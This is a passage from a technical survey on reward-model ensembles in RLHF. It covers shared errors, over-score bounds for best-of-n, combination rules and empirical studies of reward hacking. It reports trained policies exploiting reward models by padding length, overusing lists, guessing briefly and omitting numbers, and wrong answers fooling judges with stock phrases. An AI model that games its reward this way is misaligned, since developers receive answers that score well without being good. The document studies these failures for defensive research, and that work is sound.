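Afrin and Shihab prove a general result of this kind in a few lines. Take any function h(x) that averages zero over the possible answers to each prompt. Add it to the deserved score and subtract it from the shared error:

q′(x) = q(x) + h(x) and c′(x) = c(x) − h(x)

Every member's score stays the same, because q′(x) + c′(x) + uᵢ(x) equals q(x) + c(x) + uᵢ(x). Anything calculated from the scores, including their disagreement and correlations, also stays the same, so it cannot distinguish the two situations, although their shared errors differ. The condition on h only preserves the convention that errors average to zero for each prompt.

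For example, suppose two members give answer A scores of 3.1 and 2.9, and answer B scores of 1.1 and 0.9. The correct scores may be 3 for A and 1 for B, in which case the members share no error. Or the correct scores may be 1 for A and 3 for B, in which case the members share an error that raises A's score by 2 points and lowers B's by 2 points. The members' scores are the same in both cases, so adding a thousand more members that agree with these two would not show which scores are correct.

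One can get around this result by making assumptions about the shared errors. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) does this, and Afrin and Shihab included its method in their audit of combination rules. The method models how many judges' scores vary together across many answers, using a few hidden factors and some direct links between judges. The version for continuous scores assumes that the strongest shared factor is quality and treats the others as sources of bias. Where this assumption is doubtful, Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the quality factor.

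The tests used 11 to 20 language-model judges. On six datasets of numerical ratings, the continuous version of the method always had a lower error than the plain average, by a mean of 17%. On six datasets of categories or preferences, it was less accurate than the plain average on three, and on one of those it was right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for the plain average. A second version, designed for discrete judgements, beat the plain average on all six of these datasets.

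The researchers also tested deliberately wrong answers that used a stock phrase to fool the judges. A majority vote accepted 67% of those with "Thought process:" and 56% of those with "Solution". The discrete version of CARE reduced these rates to 0% and 37%. Structural assumptions can remove much shared error, but they are risky under optimisation. As a policy learns to exploit a misleading feature, that feature may explain more of the shared variation in scores than quality does, and CARE could then mistake it for quality.

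### Measuring errors against an imperfect judge

Researchers often use a stronger reward model as the truth because human ratings are expensive. If this judge's score is q(x) + η(x), where η(x) is its own error, the measured error of member i is

c(x) + uᵢ(x) − η(x)

The judge's error appears in every member's measured error, so it looks exactly like an error the members share. If it is independent of the members' errors and has variance τ², it adds τ² to the variance of each measured error, to the covariance of each pair, and to the variance of the mean error. It does not change the disagreement between members.

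The distortion can be large. Suppose five members have independent errors of variance 1, so their effective number is 5. If their errors are measured against a judge whose error variance is also 1, every measured variance is 2 and every covariance is 1. The correlation then appears to be 0.5 and the effective number 1.67. Afrin and Shihab's estimate of 1.5 for four reward models also relied on a learned judge, so the true figure may be higher.

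A judge that shares the members' errors distorts the result in the more dangerous direction, making the ensemble look much safer than it is. If η(x) equals c(x), perhaps because the judge learned from the same comparisons, the shared error cancels out and the measured error is just uᵢ(x).

Afrin and Shihab propose measuring the members' errors against each of two judges and calculating the covariance between the two sets of measurements. The judges' errors drop out of the covariance if they are independent of each other and of the members' errors. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, a single noisy judge gave estimates of up to 1.626, while two judges gave estimates between 0.621 and 0.623.

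Finding two independent judges is harder. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, both outside the ensemble. The models' rank correlation was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The negative correlation suggests that at least one model was a poor guide to quality on those prompts. Choosing judges from different families also does not guarantee that their errors are independent. Combining an exact checker with a learned judge would be more credible, but exact checkers exist only for some tasks.

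Without strong assumptions, measuring shared error requires trusted labels, and possibly a great many. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify an upper limit on the error variance for mathematics problems with checkable answers, using one pair of answers to each of 80 problems. The typical estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, so the certificate was useless for all 855 combinations of ensemble, rule and number of samples they examined. They calculate that they would have needed about 100,000 pairs. The method is conservative because it makes few assumptions about the errors, but labels on this scale are least likely to exist for rare cases.

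If all members make an error with equal strength, changing the mixture weights cannot remove it, even when the labels are perfect. Developers would have to use the labels differently, for instance to retrain the members or to fit a separate correction for answer length. Such a correction would cover only the errors that appear in the labelled answers.

### How search magnifies the remaining error

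Best-of-n favours answers with large positive errors, and Afrin and Shihab bound the over-score that results. Leaving aside offsets that are the same for all answers to a prompt, the chosen answer's expected over-score is at most

√(2v · log n)

where v limits the spread of the combined score's error, as explained below, and log is the natural logarithm. If the errors are normally distributed, v is their variance. The table gives the bound for members with an error variance of 1.

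| Ensemble | v | Bound for 4 samples | Bound for 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1 | 1.67 | 2.63 |
| Five members, correlation 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.29 | 2.04 |
| Unlimited members, correlation 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.18 | 1.86 |
| Five members, independent errors | 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.18 |

Going from 4 to 32 samples raises the bound by 58%. With a correlation of 0.5, adding members cannot offset this increase, because the bound for 32 samples and unlimited members is still higher than the bound for 4 samples and one member.

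The proof starts from the fact that the chosen answer's over-score cannot exceed the largest error among the n samples. Let z₁ to zₙ be these errors and t any positive number. Then e^(t · largest error) is at most the sum of e^(t · z₁) to e^(t · zₙ). Afrin and Shihab assume that each of these terms averages at most e^(t²v/2). It follows that the largest error averages at most

log(n)/t + t · v/2

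This is smallest when t is √(2 · log n/v), which gives the bound. A similar argument shows that, on average, the chosen answer's true quality falls short of the best sample's by at most twice this bound.

The assumption about e^(t · z) means that the errors average zero and that large errors are roughly no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. The samples need not be independent, and the search may adapt to earlier scores, as long as the assumption still holds given all earlier samples and scores. Training a policy can violate this assumption by moving the policy towards answers that the members systematically overrate.

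Actual over-scores can be much lower than the bound. For independent, normally distributed errors with variance 1, the largest error averages 1.03 among 4 samples and 2.07 among 32. The chosen answer's over-score is lower still, because part of its high score usually reflects real quality. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normal errors, this over-score never averaged more than 56% of the bound. They also tested two real reward models, measuring errors against a stronger one. The largest error in the two models' average score was 0.44 with 4 samples and 1.02 with 32, compared with bounds of 1.39 and 2.20.

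The assumption is most likely to mislead in rare cases. Suppose that all members score 1% of answers 10 points too high and the rest correctly. The error variance is then only 0.99, and using that for v gives a bound of 3.0 for 100 samples. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 answers is overrated, so the largest error averages 6.2 points after subtracting the mean error. For errors like these, the assumption holds only if v is about 10.7, which gives a bound of 9.9. A developer who estimates v from the variance on ordinary samples could therefore badly underestimate the danger.

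### What a very large ensemble converges to

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a corresponding result for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It assumes that the ensemble's members are drawn independently from one distribution of reward models, such as repeated runs of the same training procedure with different seeds. Let r̄ be the average reward over that distribution. As the number of members k grows, the ensemble's mean score approaches r̄, and the true quality of the best policy for the ensemble approaches that of the best policy for r̄. The difference in quality shrinks at a rate of 1/√k, so quadrupling the number of members roughly halves it.

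If r̄ equals the deserved score, the limit is the policy that developers want. But r̄ contains any error that all members share, and the limit is then the policy that is best for the wrong reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the reward hacking that Eisenstein and colleagues still observed with ensembles.

The proof has two steps. The root-mean-square difference between the ensemble's mean score and r̄, measured on the starting policy's answers, shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, as it does for any average of independent draws. The researchers then show that two rewards that are close on those answers lead to policies of similar true quality. The difference in quality is at most the difference between the rewards, times the standard deviation of true quality, times a constant that can be as large as

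e^(2B/λ) / λ

where B is the largest absolute score and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. The written proof covers only the case in which r̄ is correct, but the same steps work for any r̄.

The constant makes the guarantee weak when the penalty λ is small. With scores between −1 and 1, the constant is at most 7.4 for λ = 1 and 109 for λ = 0.5, but for λ = 0.1 the limit is nearly five billion. Actual differences may be far smaller than these worst-case limits, but the theorem gives no practical assurance for a five-member ensemble under strong optimisation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles experimentally.

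In the earlier example, a bad kind of answer makes up 2% of the starting policy's output. Suppose that members overrate this kind by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between members, and that λ is 1. With four members, the mean over-score is typically between 2.5 and 3.5 points, and training raises the share of bad answers to between 20% and 40%. With 100 members, the share typically rises to between 27% and 31%. Adding members makes the outcome more predictable, but the share converges to 29% rather than returning to 2%.

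If the members' errors on this kind of answer had instead averaged zero, the share would have settled at 2%. Training members in different ways, as CART would require, could change r̄ itself, so the theorem does not rule out gains from doing so. A new kind of member brings r̄ closer to the deserved score if its own error on these answers is smaller than 3 points, or if it underrates them modestly.

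## What happens when a policy is optimised against an ensemble

Experiments on optimisation against ensembles have mostly used between two and ten reward models, and several have tested combination rules more cautious than the plain average. None used members selected for their circuits, or mixture weights fitted to rare cases, as CART would. But they do show which errors an ensemble removes when a policy is optimised against it.

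### The minimum and the disagreement penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean with two other rules. The minimum takes the lowest member score. The disagreement penalty uses

mean of the scores − κ · variance of the scores

where the developer chooses κ. The table applies the three rules to an ensemble of three, with κ at 0.5.

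| Members' scores | Deserved score | Mean | Minimum | Mean less penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Taking the minimum prevents an over-score if at least one member does not over-score the answer. However, it also lets one member's mistake lower a good answer's score, by 3 points in the second row. The variance penalty lowers the score whenever members disagree, whether the outlying score is too high or too low. It also depends on the scale of the scores, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100. Some researchers avoid this problem by subtracting the standard deviation instead. Neither rule helps in the last row, where all members make the same error.

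Using the lowest score in the ensemble can penalise unfamiliar answers even if the members' errors average zero. With five members and independent, normally distributed errors, the minimum is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the deserved score. If the standard deviation were the same for every answer, this would lower all scores by the same amount on average and favour none of them. But if it is 0.5 on familiar answers and 2 on unfamiliar ones, an unfamiliar answer has to be about 1.7 points better to get the same average score. Taking the minimum then discourages unfamiliar answers whether they are exploits or real improvements.

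For CART's specialists, taking the minimum score can be much better than using any fixed weights. In the earlier example, each of three specialists scored its own kind of rare case correctly and the other kinds 2 points too high. The minimum is therefore correct on the first three kinds and 2 points too high on the fourth. Its mean squared error is 1, the same as with perfect gating, and it needs no labels or gate. But this depends on the specialists erring upwards. If each were equally likely to be 2 points too high or too low outside its own kind, the minimum's mean squared error on the first three kinds would be 3, compared with 0.89 for the mean.

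In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) object that penalising each answer separately is too pessimistic. Suppose one ensemble member scores answers A and B at 4 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 4. The minimum score is 0 for both answers, but a policy that gives each answer half the time earns 2 on average, whichever member is right. They therefore search for the plausible reward function that is worst for the policy as a whole.

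### Early experiments with members that differ by seed

A disagreement penalty is useful only if members disagree where they are wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this with reward models that started from the same pretrained language model. Each member had different random starting values in its last layer and trained on a different subset of about half the comparisons.

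Gleave and Irving first used disagreement between ensemble members to decide which comparisons people should label. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons of Reddit summaries at random and chose the one on which the members disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, the resulting reward model was not significantly better than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. In a second experiment, they treated the predictions of a model trained on all the data as the truth. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and their error was at most 0.36, although it rose somewhat with more members and larger models. The researchers suspected that the members were too similar because of their shared pretraining.

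Coste and colleagues studied optimisation itself, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement. This model labelled the training comparisons and later graded the policy's answers. The researchers used the labels to train ensembles of five much smaller reward models, most often with 44 million parameters each. The members of an ensemble were trained on identical data and differed only in random seed. In one version of the experiment, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

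The experiments used best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples. Without label noise, all three rules (mean, minimum and penalty) avoided over-optimisation and raised the final grade by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. With noise, the gain reached about 75%, but grades under the mean eventually declined, while grades under the minimum and the penalty did not. The percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary, but whether grades rise or fall does not depend on it.

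In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules alone reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with λ at 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the final grade. With a single reward model, stopping it took a λ of 0.2, which did noticeably lower the grade. The ensemble therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before its answers got worse.

### Members with different pretraining

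Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether different pretraining would make ensemble members more useful. They formed ensembles of five from the 25 reward models per task and size described earlier. Some ensembles combined members from five different pretraining runs, while others used five members from the same run that differed only in the seed used to train them on comparisons. The researchers used a larger reward model, trained on the same comparisons, to measure how often the optimised policy's answers beat the starting policy's.

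| Reward used in best-of-n for Reddit summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Five members with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |
| Five members with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |

These figures are for the largest reward models and the plain average. More than half of the total 4.7-point gain required different pretraining, even though the pretraining runs differed only in their seed, which also determined which part of the same text corpus each model saw.

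Evaluation by a separate language model that had not been trained on the comparisons gave similar results. Single reward models did significantly worse than ensembles on both summaries and a digital assistant's replies. The advantage of different pretraining was significant only for summaries. Differences between combination rules were generally small, with the mean at or near the top and the minimum worse overall. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only when the task was summarisation and the reward models were the smaller ones.

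Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further than best-of-n did and produced clear reward hacking. The larger reward model's grades fell while the training objective kept rising. This happened most with single reward models, often with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining, and least with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. With separately pretrained members, grades fell only when the members were the smallest reward models, with 220 million parameters. The separate language model detected more hacking than the larger reward model did, probably because the larger reward model had learned from the same comparisons as the ensemble.

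Eisenstein and colleagues also counted particular habits in the policies' answers, using ensembles with different pretraining and the plain average:

- The assistant's replies took the form of lists about 50% of the time after training. In the human comparisons, the rate was about 8% among both preferred and rejected replies.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post. Annotators had preferred longer summaries and more copying, but only slightly.
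- A policy trained to write factually consistent news summaries made them shorter and left out numbers. Such a summary has fewer claims that could contradict the article.

The ensemble failed to prevent these habits because its members rewarded them too. The members only partly agreed on lists. The rate rose to about 50% for policies trained individually against three of the five members, so the mean followed the majority. A more cautious rule for combining scores might have helped with lists, but the researchers show these habits only for the mean.

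Small differences between members can grow too slowly to stop an exploit. Suppose three members give undeserved bonuses of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 points for each extra sentence. Ten extra sentences earn 5 points under the mean, 4 under the minimum and 4.2 under the mean less one standard deviation. All three scores rise without limit as the answer gets longer. Subtracting κ times the variance eventually stops the rise, because variance grows with the square of the number of extra sentences, but with κ at 0.5 the score keeps rising until there are 75 of them.

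### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Both found that ensembles beat single reward models, so they disagree about the errors that remain.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each study could detect. In the first, the 7-billion-parameter model supplied the labels and the final grades. If it rated lists or long answers too highly, a policy that overused them could still get good grades. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and looked directly for habits in the policy's answers, so they could notice an exploit that all the reward models scored highly.

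The kinds of label error also differed. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which doesn't favour any type of answer. Any resulting errors in the reward models are likely to vary with the seed, and an ensemble handles such errors well. Human annotators can consistently prefer longer answers, and every member can learn that preference. This difference may also explain why the cautious rules helped more in the first study, where small members trained on noisy labels probably had larger member-specific errors.

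Finally, Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence at a chosen value of λ, whereas Coste and colleagues measured the policy at successive points within a run. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that a policy measured partway through a run may not yet have reached the highest reward possible at that distance from the starting policy. Less complete optimisation would leave some exploits undiscovered.

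The ensemble members in the first study all shared the same pretraining, so differences in pretraining cannot explain its more optimistic result. If anything, shared pretraining should have made the ensemble weaker.

### Cheaper ensembles

At two bytes per parameter, a reward model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes of memory, and five take about 70. During reinforcement learning, the policy and the data needed to update it also take up memory. Researchers have tried to get the benefits of an ensemble while storing most of the network only once.

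*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) gave a single network three linear output layers and used the lowest of their three scores as the reward. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy was optimised against this reward and graded by a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model. When the policy was optimised against one ordinary reward model instead, its grades rose and then fell as optimisation continued. The network with three output layers did about as well as three separate reward models, and needed one training pass through the comparisons, whereas each separate model had three passes.

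This design cannot support CART's weighted sum. A linear output layer multiplies the network's final vector by fixed numbers, so a weighted sum of several such layers is itself a single linear layer. Once training is finished, averaging three scores gives exactly the same result as an ordinary reward model whose last layer is the average of the three. Having several layers helps only with a rule such as the minimum, which can take its score from different layers for different answers.

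Low-rank adapters allow members to differ more. An adapter adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to a large matrix in the network, which stays fixed. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has about 66,000 trainable numbers, or 0.4% of the original 16.8 million. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared these designs on a 7-billion-parameter model, with three members per ensemble.

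In best-of-n, adapters did about as well as fully separate reward models, and these two methods did best. Separate models needed too much memory for reinforcement learning. The policy trained against the adapters scored 4.35 out of 10 on MT-Bench, and the one trained against a shared network with three output layers scored 4.20, but the ranges overlap given the reported margins of 0.12 and 0.10. Combining the rewards by their mean worked about as well as a rule that subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation. The adapters worked well only after the whole network had been trained on part of the comparisons, which also made the members more alike.

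Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary adapters were too similar for their disagreement to be a good warning of over-optimisation. Disagreement rose quickly at the start of optimisation, then changed too little to separate good answers from over-optimised ones. The team therefore added a training term that rewards adapters for pointing in different directions. With five adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy from 71.0% to 72.0%, compared with 68.5% for one fully trained reward model. Disagreement also rose more steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point.

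Optimising the mean of the more varied adapters still produced substantial over-optimisation. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean stopped it in Zhai and colleagues' summarisation test, as judged by a larger reward model, but they warn that this penalty may also suppress good answers close to the training data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, by contrast, saw little difference between the rules. More varied members may have made the penalty more informative, but the studies also used different models, tasks and judges.

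### Averaging the parameters instead of the scores

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averaged the parameters of several reward models to get one model that takes no more compute to run than any one of them. This works only if the models share their pretraining, because the parameters of separately pretrained networks are organised differently. The models differed in the order of their training data, in settings such as the learning rate, and in the checkpoint from which training started.

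A large language model both labelled the comparisons and judged the results. A policy trained against a reward model made by averaging the parameters of six models beat one trained against the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. Averaging ten models delayed reward hacking further but did not improve the best result. With two models, averaging parameters led to better policies than averaging scores. The researchers did not train policies against larger score-averaging ensembles, so this comparison does not cover the five-member ensembles in other studies.

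Ramé and colleagues explain the advantage with a simplified model in which each training run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging the scores of many runs makes the feature's contribution proportional to p, while averaging their parameters makes it proportional to p². This is because a feature affects the score through two parts of the network, one that detects it and one that gives it a weight, and averaging the parameters multiplies each part by p.

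A feature that only 10% of runs learn therefore keeps 10% of its strength in an average of scores and 1% in an average of parameters. Averaging parameters may thus help with randomly flipped labels, which different runs memorise in different ways. In a test by Ramé and colleagues, the model with averaged parameters fit fewer flipped labels. But if every run learns to reward length, both methods keep the whole error. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that their method would probably preserve such an error.

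The same calculation suggests that averaging parameters is a poor fit for CART. If only one of five members has learned to handle a certain rare case, averaging scores keeps a fifth of that skill, while averaging parameters keeps about a twenty-fifth. Parameter averaging mostly keeps what all members have learned, so it tends to remove specialised circuits, whether or not they are useful. It also produces a single model, so there is no disagreement between members to use as a warning.

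### Experiments from 2026

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the disagreement penalty on more recent models. They compared a single reward model with an ensemble of three smaller ones that had about the same total size. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a judge outside the ensemble preferred the policy's answer to a human-written reference answer.

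| Task and policy | Before training | Single reward model | Ensemble with penalty | Worst case for whole policy | Fragile updates reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
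| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On summaries, the ensemble did worse than a single reward model in all four settings. On general instructions, training against a single reward model made the policy worse. Training against the ensemble prevented most or all of this damage but barely improved the policy. Several of the ensemble's figures come from a single run, and its smaller reward models put it at a disadvantage. For the smallest policy, however, using larger reward models in the ensemble did not improve its result on summaries. A developer with limited memory may therefore do better with one large reward model than with several small ones.

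The last two columns are for methods that use only one reward model. The first is the method of Zhang, Ton and colleagues, which gives an answer high uncertainty if the vector that the reward model computes for it points in a direction that was uncommon in the training data. This tests for rare inputs more directly than disagreement does, and it can give a warning even where all members of an ensemble would agree. It beat the ensemble in four of the six settings.

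The last column is Ono and colleagues' own method. In their form of reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to each prompt. Training then makes those with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. For each answer, the researchers calculate how far the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to move before the answer crossed the average:

distance of its score from the average score / distance of its vector from the average vector

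An answer whose score is 0.5 above average and whose vector is 10 units from the average gets a value of 0.05. If its vector were 2 units away, it would get 0.25. The method reduces the influence of answers with low values and can reverse it. It had the best result in five of the six settings. However, it did not prevent a collapse when the KL penalty was very weak, and it does not protect against errors the reward model is confident about.

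These are still small policies, and judges of this kind can share errors with the models they grade. The recent theoretical work is also cautious about ensembles. Afrin and Shihab conclude from earlier studies that members with different seeds or base models may still make the same errors on the outputs that optimisation produces. Monteiro Paes and colleagues make a similar point about members that start from the same base model.

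The amount of preference data may limit ensembles too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit on the improvement in true quality of roughly

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality across answers, K is the KL divergence between the new and old policies, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A square-root-of-log-M curve closely fitted their experiments, which used reward models of up to 4 billion parameters and treated a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth.

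This limit holds however one uses the comparisons, so within this model an ensemble of five members trained on the same data cannot exceed it. Suppose pM is 3,000 for a common kind of prompt and 30 for a rare one. The policy can then usefully move by a KL of about 8.0 on the common prompts but only 3.4 on the rare ones. A single penalty strength could easily be right for common prompts and too weak for rare ones. However, the theory assumes that the true qualities of different answers are unrelated, while real reward models use pretrained knowledge to generalise between answers.

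### Why fitted weights go out of date

CART fits its mixture weights before the policy begins to change. The best weights depend on the members' errors, which depend on the mix of answers, and that mix changes during training, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out.

For example, an ensemble might have two members with independent errors that have variances of 0.25 and 1 on ordinary answers. Only member 1 overrates padded answers, by 3 points. To isolate the effect of the errors, this example assumes that all answers deserve the same score. If 2% of the starting policy's answers are padded, member 1's mean squared error is 0.25 + 0.02 · 9, or 0.43. The least-squares fit gives member 1 a weight of 1/(0.43 + 1), or 0.70.

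The mixture overrates padding by 2.1 points, so training with a KL penalty of λ = 0.5 raises the share of padded answers from 2% to about 58%. On this new mix of answers, member 1's mean squared error is about 5.4 and its best weight is only 0.16. The original weights, which were optimal for the answers the developer fitted them on, are therefore far from optimal after training.

Refitting the weights once is not enough. If the developer restarts training with a weight of 0.16 for member 1, only 5% of answers end up padded. Member 1 looks accurate again on those answers, so refitting raises its weight to 0.59, and another round of training would raise the padded share to 41%. Refitting after training leaves the weight unchanged only when it is about 0.37, where 16% of answers are padded. Even then, padded answers are eight times as common as at the start, because least squares trades some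 over-scoring for less noise. Keeping padded answers from earlier rounds in the labelled set would help prevent the weights from swinging back.

Measurements during training confirm that the errors change. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on, and that the disagreement was greatest when the KL penalty was weak or the models had different pretraining. Ono and colleagues found that, under ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers fell towards 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. If every member of the ensemble gets that close to 50%, changing their weights cannot restore much accuracy.

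Developers could regularly label a sample of the current policy's answers and refit the weights on the ensemble's members. This takes far fewer labels than retraining the members themselves, but each round needs new trusted labels for rare cases. Best-of-n is an easier case because the policy stays the same, but the answers that win among 64 samples can still be very different from typical ones. The labelled set should therefore include winners chosen with the same n the developer plans to use.

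### Adding up rewards for different goals

The members of an ensemble all estimate the same thing, but developers also add up rewards for different goals, such as correctness and brevity. Optimising the sum can produce a bad policy even if each reward is accurate.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained language models on mathematics problems, rewarding them with one point for a correct answer and one for using fewer than 200 tokens. They measured pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct. Qwen3-4B reached a pass@4 of 0.634 when trained on correctness alone. Adding the brevity reward reduced this to 0.220 and shortened the average answer to 9 tokens, as the policy learned to guess without working out the solution.

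The brevity reward dominated because it was easier to earn. If a serious attempt succeeds 30% of the time but is too long, it earns 0.3 points on average, while a short guess always earns at least 1. Taking the lower of the two rewards did not help, and pass@4 was 0.219. Under that rule, a long correct solution earns nothing, while a short guess still earns a reward on the occasions when it is right.

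Giving brevity a weight of only 0.1 also failed, with a pass@4 of 0.213. The training algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose none of eight answers is correct and two are short. With a brevity weight of 0.1, each short answer gets an advantage of (0.1 − 0.025)/0.043, or about 1.7. A weight of 0.5 gives the same result because the division cancels the weight, so lowering the weight doesn't reduce the advantage of short wrong answers on hard problems like this one.

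Li, Woo and colleagues avoided this by rewarding brevity only if the answer is correct. A wrong answer scores 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1. This raised pass@4 to 0.581 and made answers 44% shorter than training on correctness alone did. To decide which reward should take priority, they briefly trained a policy on each separately and chose the reward that changed the policy least. They caution that a small change does not guarantee that the reward agrees with the true goal.

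Specialised members could cause the same problem in CART. If one member has in effect learned to score safety and another to score helpfulness, their weighted sum trades one goal against the other, and the policy may pursue the easier goal at the expense of the harder one. Li, Woo and colleagues' gate worked because an exact checker supplied the correctness reward. A reward model given the same priority would pass on its own errors, so the gate would not be a general remedy for errors in an ensemble.

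## Where shared errors come from and how members can be made to differ

Averaging does not remove an error that all members share, so an ensemble can only improve on its members if they make different mistakes. The remedy depends on why members share a mistake. They may have inherited it from the same pretrained model, learned it from the same comparisons, or made it because none of them saw a certain kind of case in training.

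### Values inherited from pretraining

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's language model Llama and the others on Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "freedom" and "success", and with communion, such as "love" and "friendship".

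The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words in the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words in the Llama-based models. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever.

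The base models already had the same leanings. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it probability q, Christian and colleagues calculate

½ · (p + q) · log(q/p)

Up to a constant and a scale factor, the logarithm is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama under training with a KL penalty. Multiplying it by the average probability removes words that neither model would write. A word with a probability of 10% in Gemma and 40% in Llama gets a value of 0.35. In a comparison of two small models, "Freedom" had the highest value and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

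To rule out differences in preference data, the researchers also trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma on the same comparisons with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then held steady. In tests with different amounts of data, offsetting the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many.

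There is no correct answer to what the greatest thing ever is, so these leanings are not clearly errors. But they show that reward models with the same base share leanings that they did not learn from the annotators. If offsetting a leaning on such a general question takes 100,000 comparisons, the score for a rare case with a few dozen comparisons will probably depend mostly on the base model.

### Different model families, similar errors

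Choosing members with different base models should cancel some of these leanings, but how much depends on whether models from different developers make different errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 language models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time among the 349 models, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Among the 71 models, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% expected from random choice.

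More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after allowing for shared developers. In the analysis of the 71 models, a pair's agreement was 2 percentage points higher if they had the same developer, and 13.5 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. In the larger collection, having the same developer added 6.6 points, the same architecture 7.6, and higher accuracy 5.0. Members chosen because they are the strongest models from several companies may therefore make much the same errors.

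Part of this agreement may be an artefact. If a question's official answer is wrong, two accurate models will both choose the right option and appear to share an error. An imperfect judge's mistakes also look like errors that the members share.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Over 1,000 items, the judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391, which makes the effective number of judges 9/(1 + 8 · 0.391), or 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole set if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. Weighting the votes by each judge's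 accuracy raised the 72.0% only to 72.2%.

Kohli also tested the judges on 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench, where the task is the same as a reward model's. The nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones. Their vote was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time.

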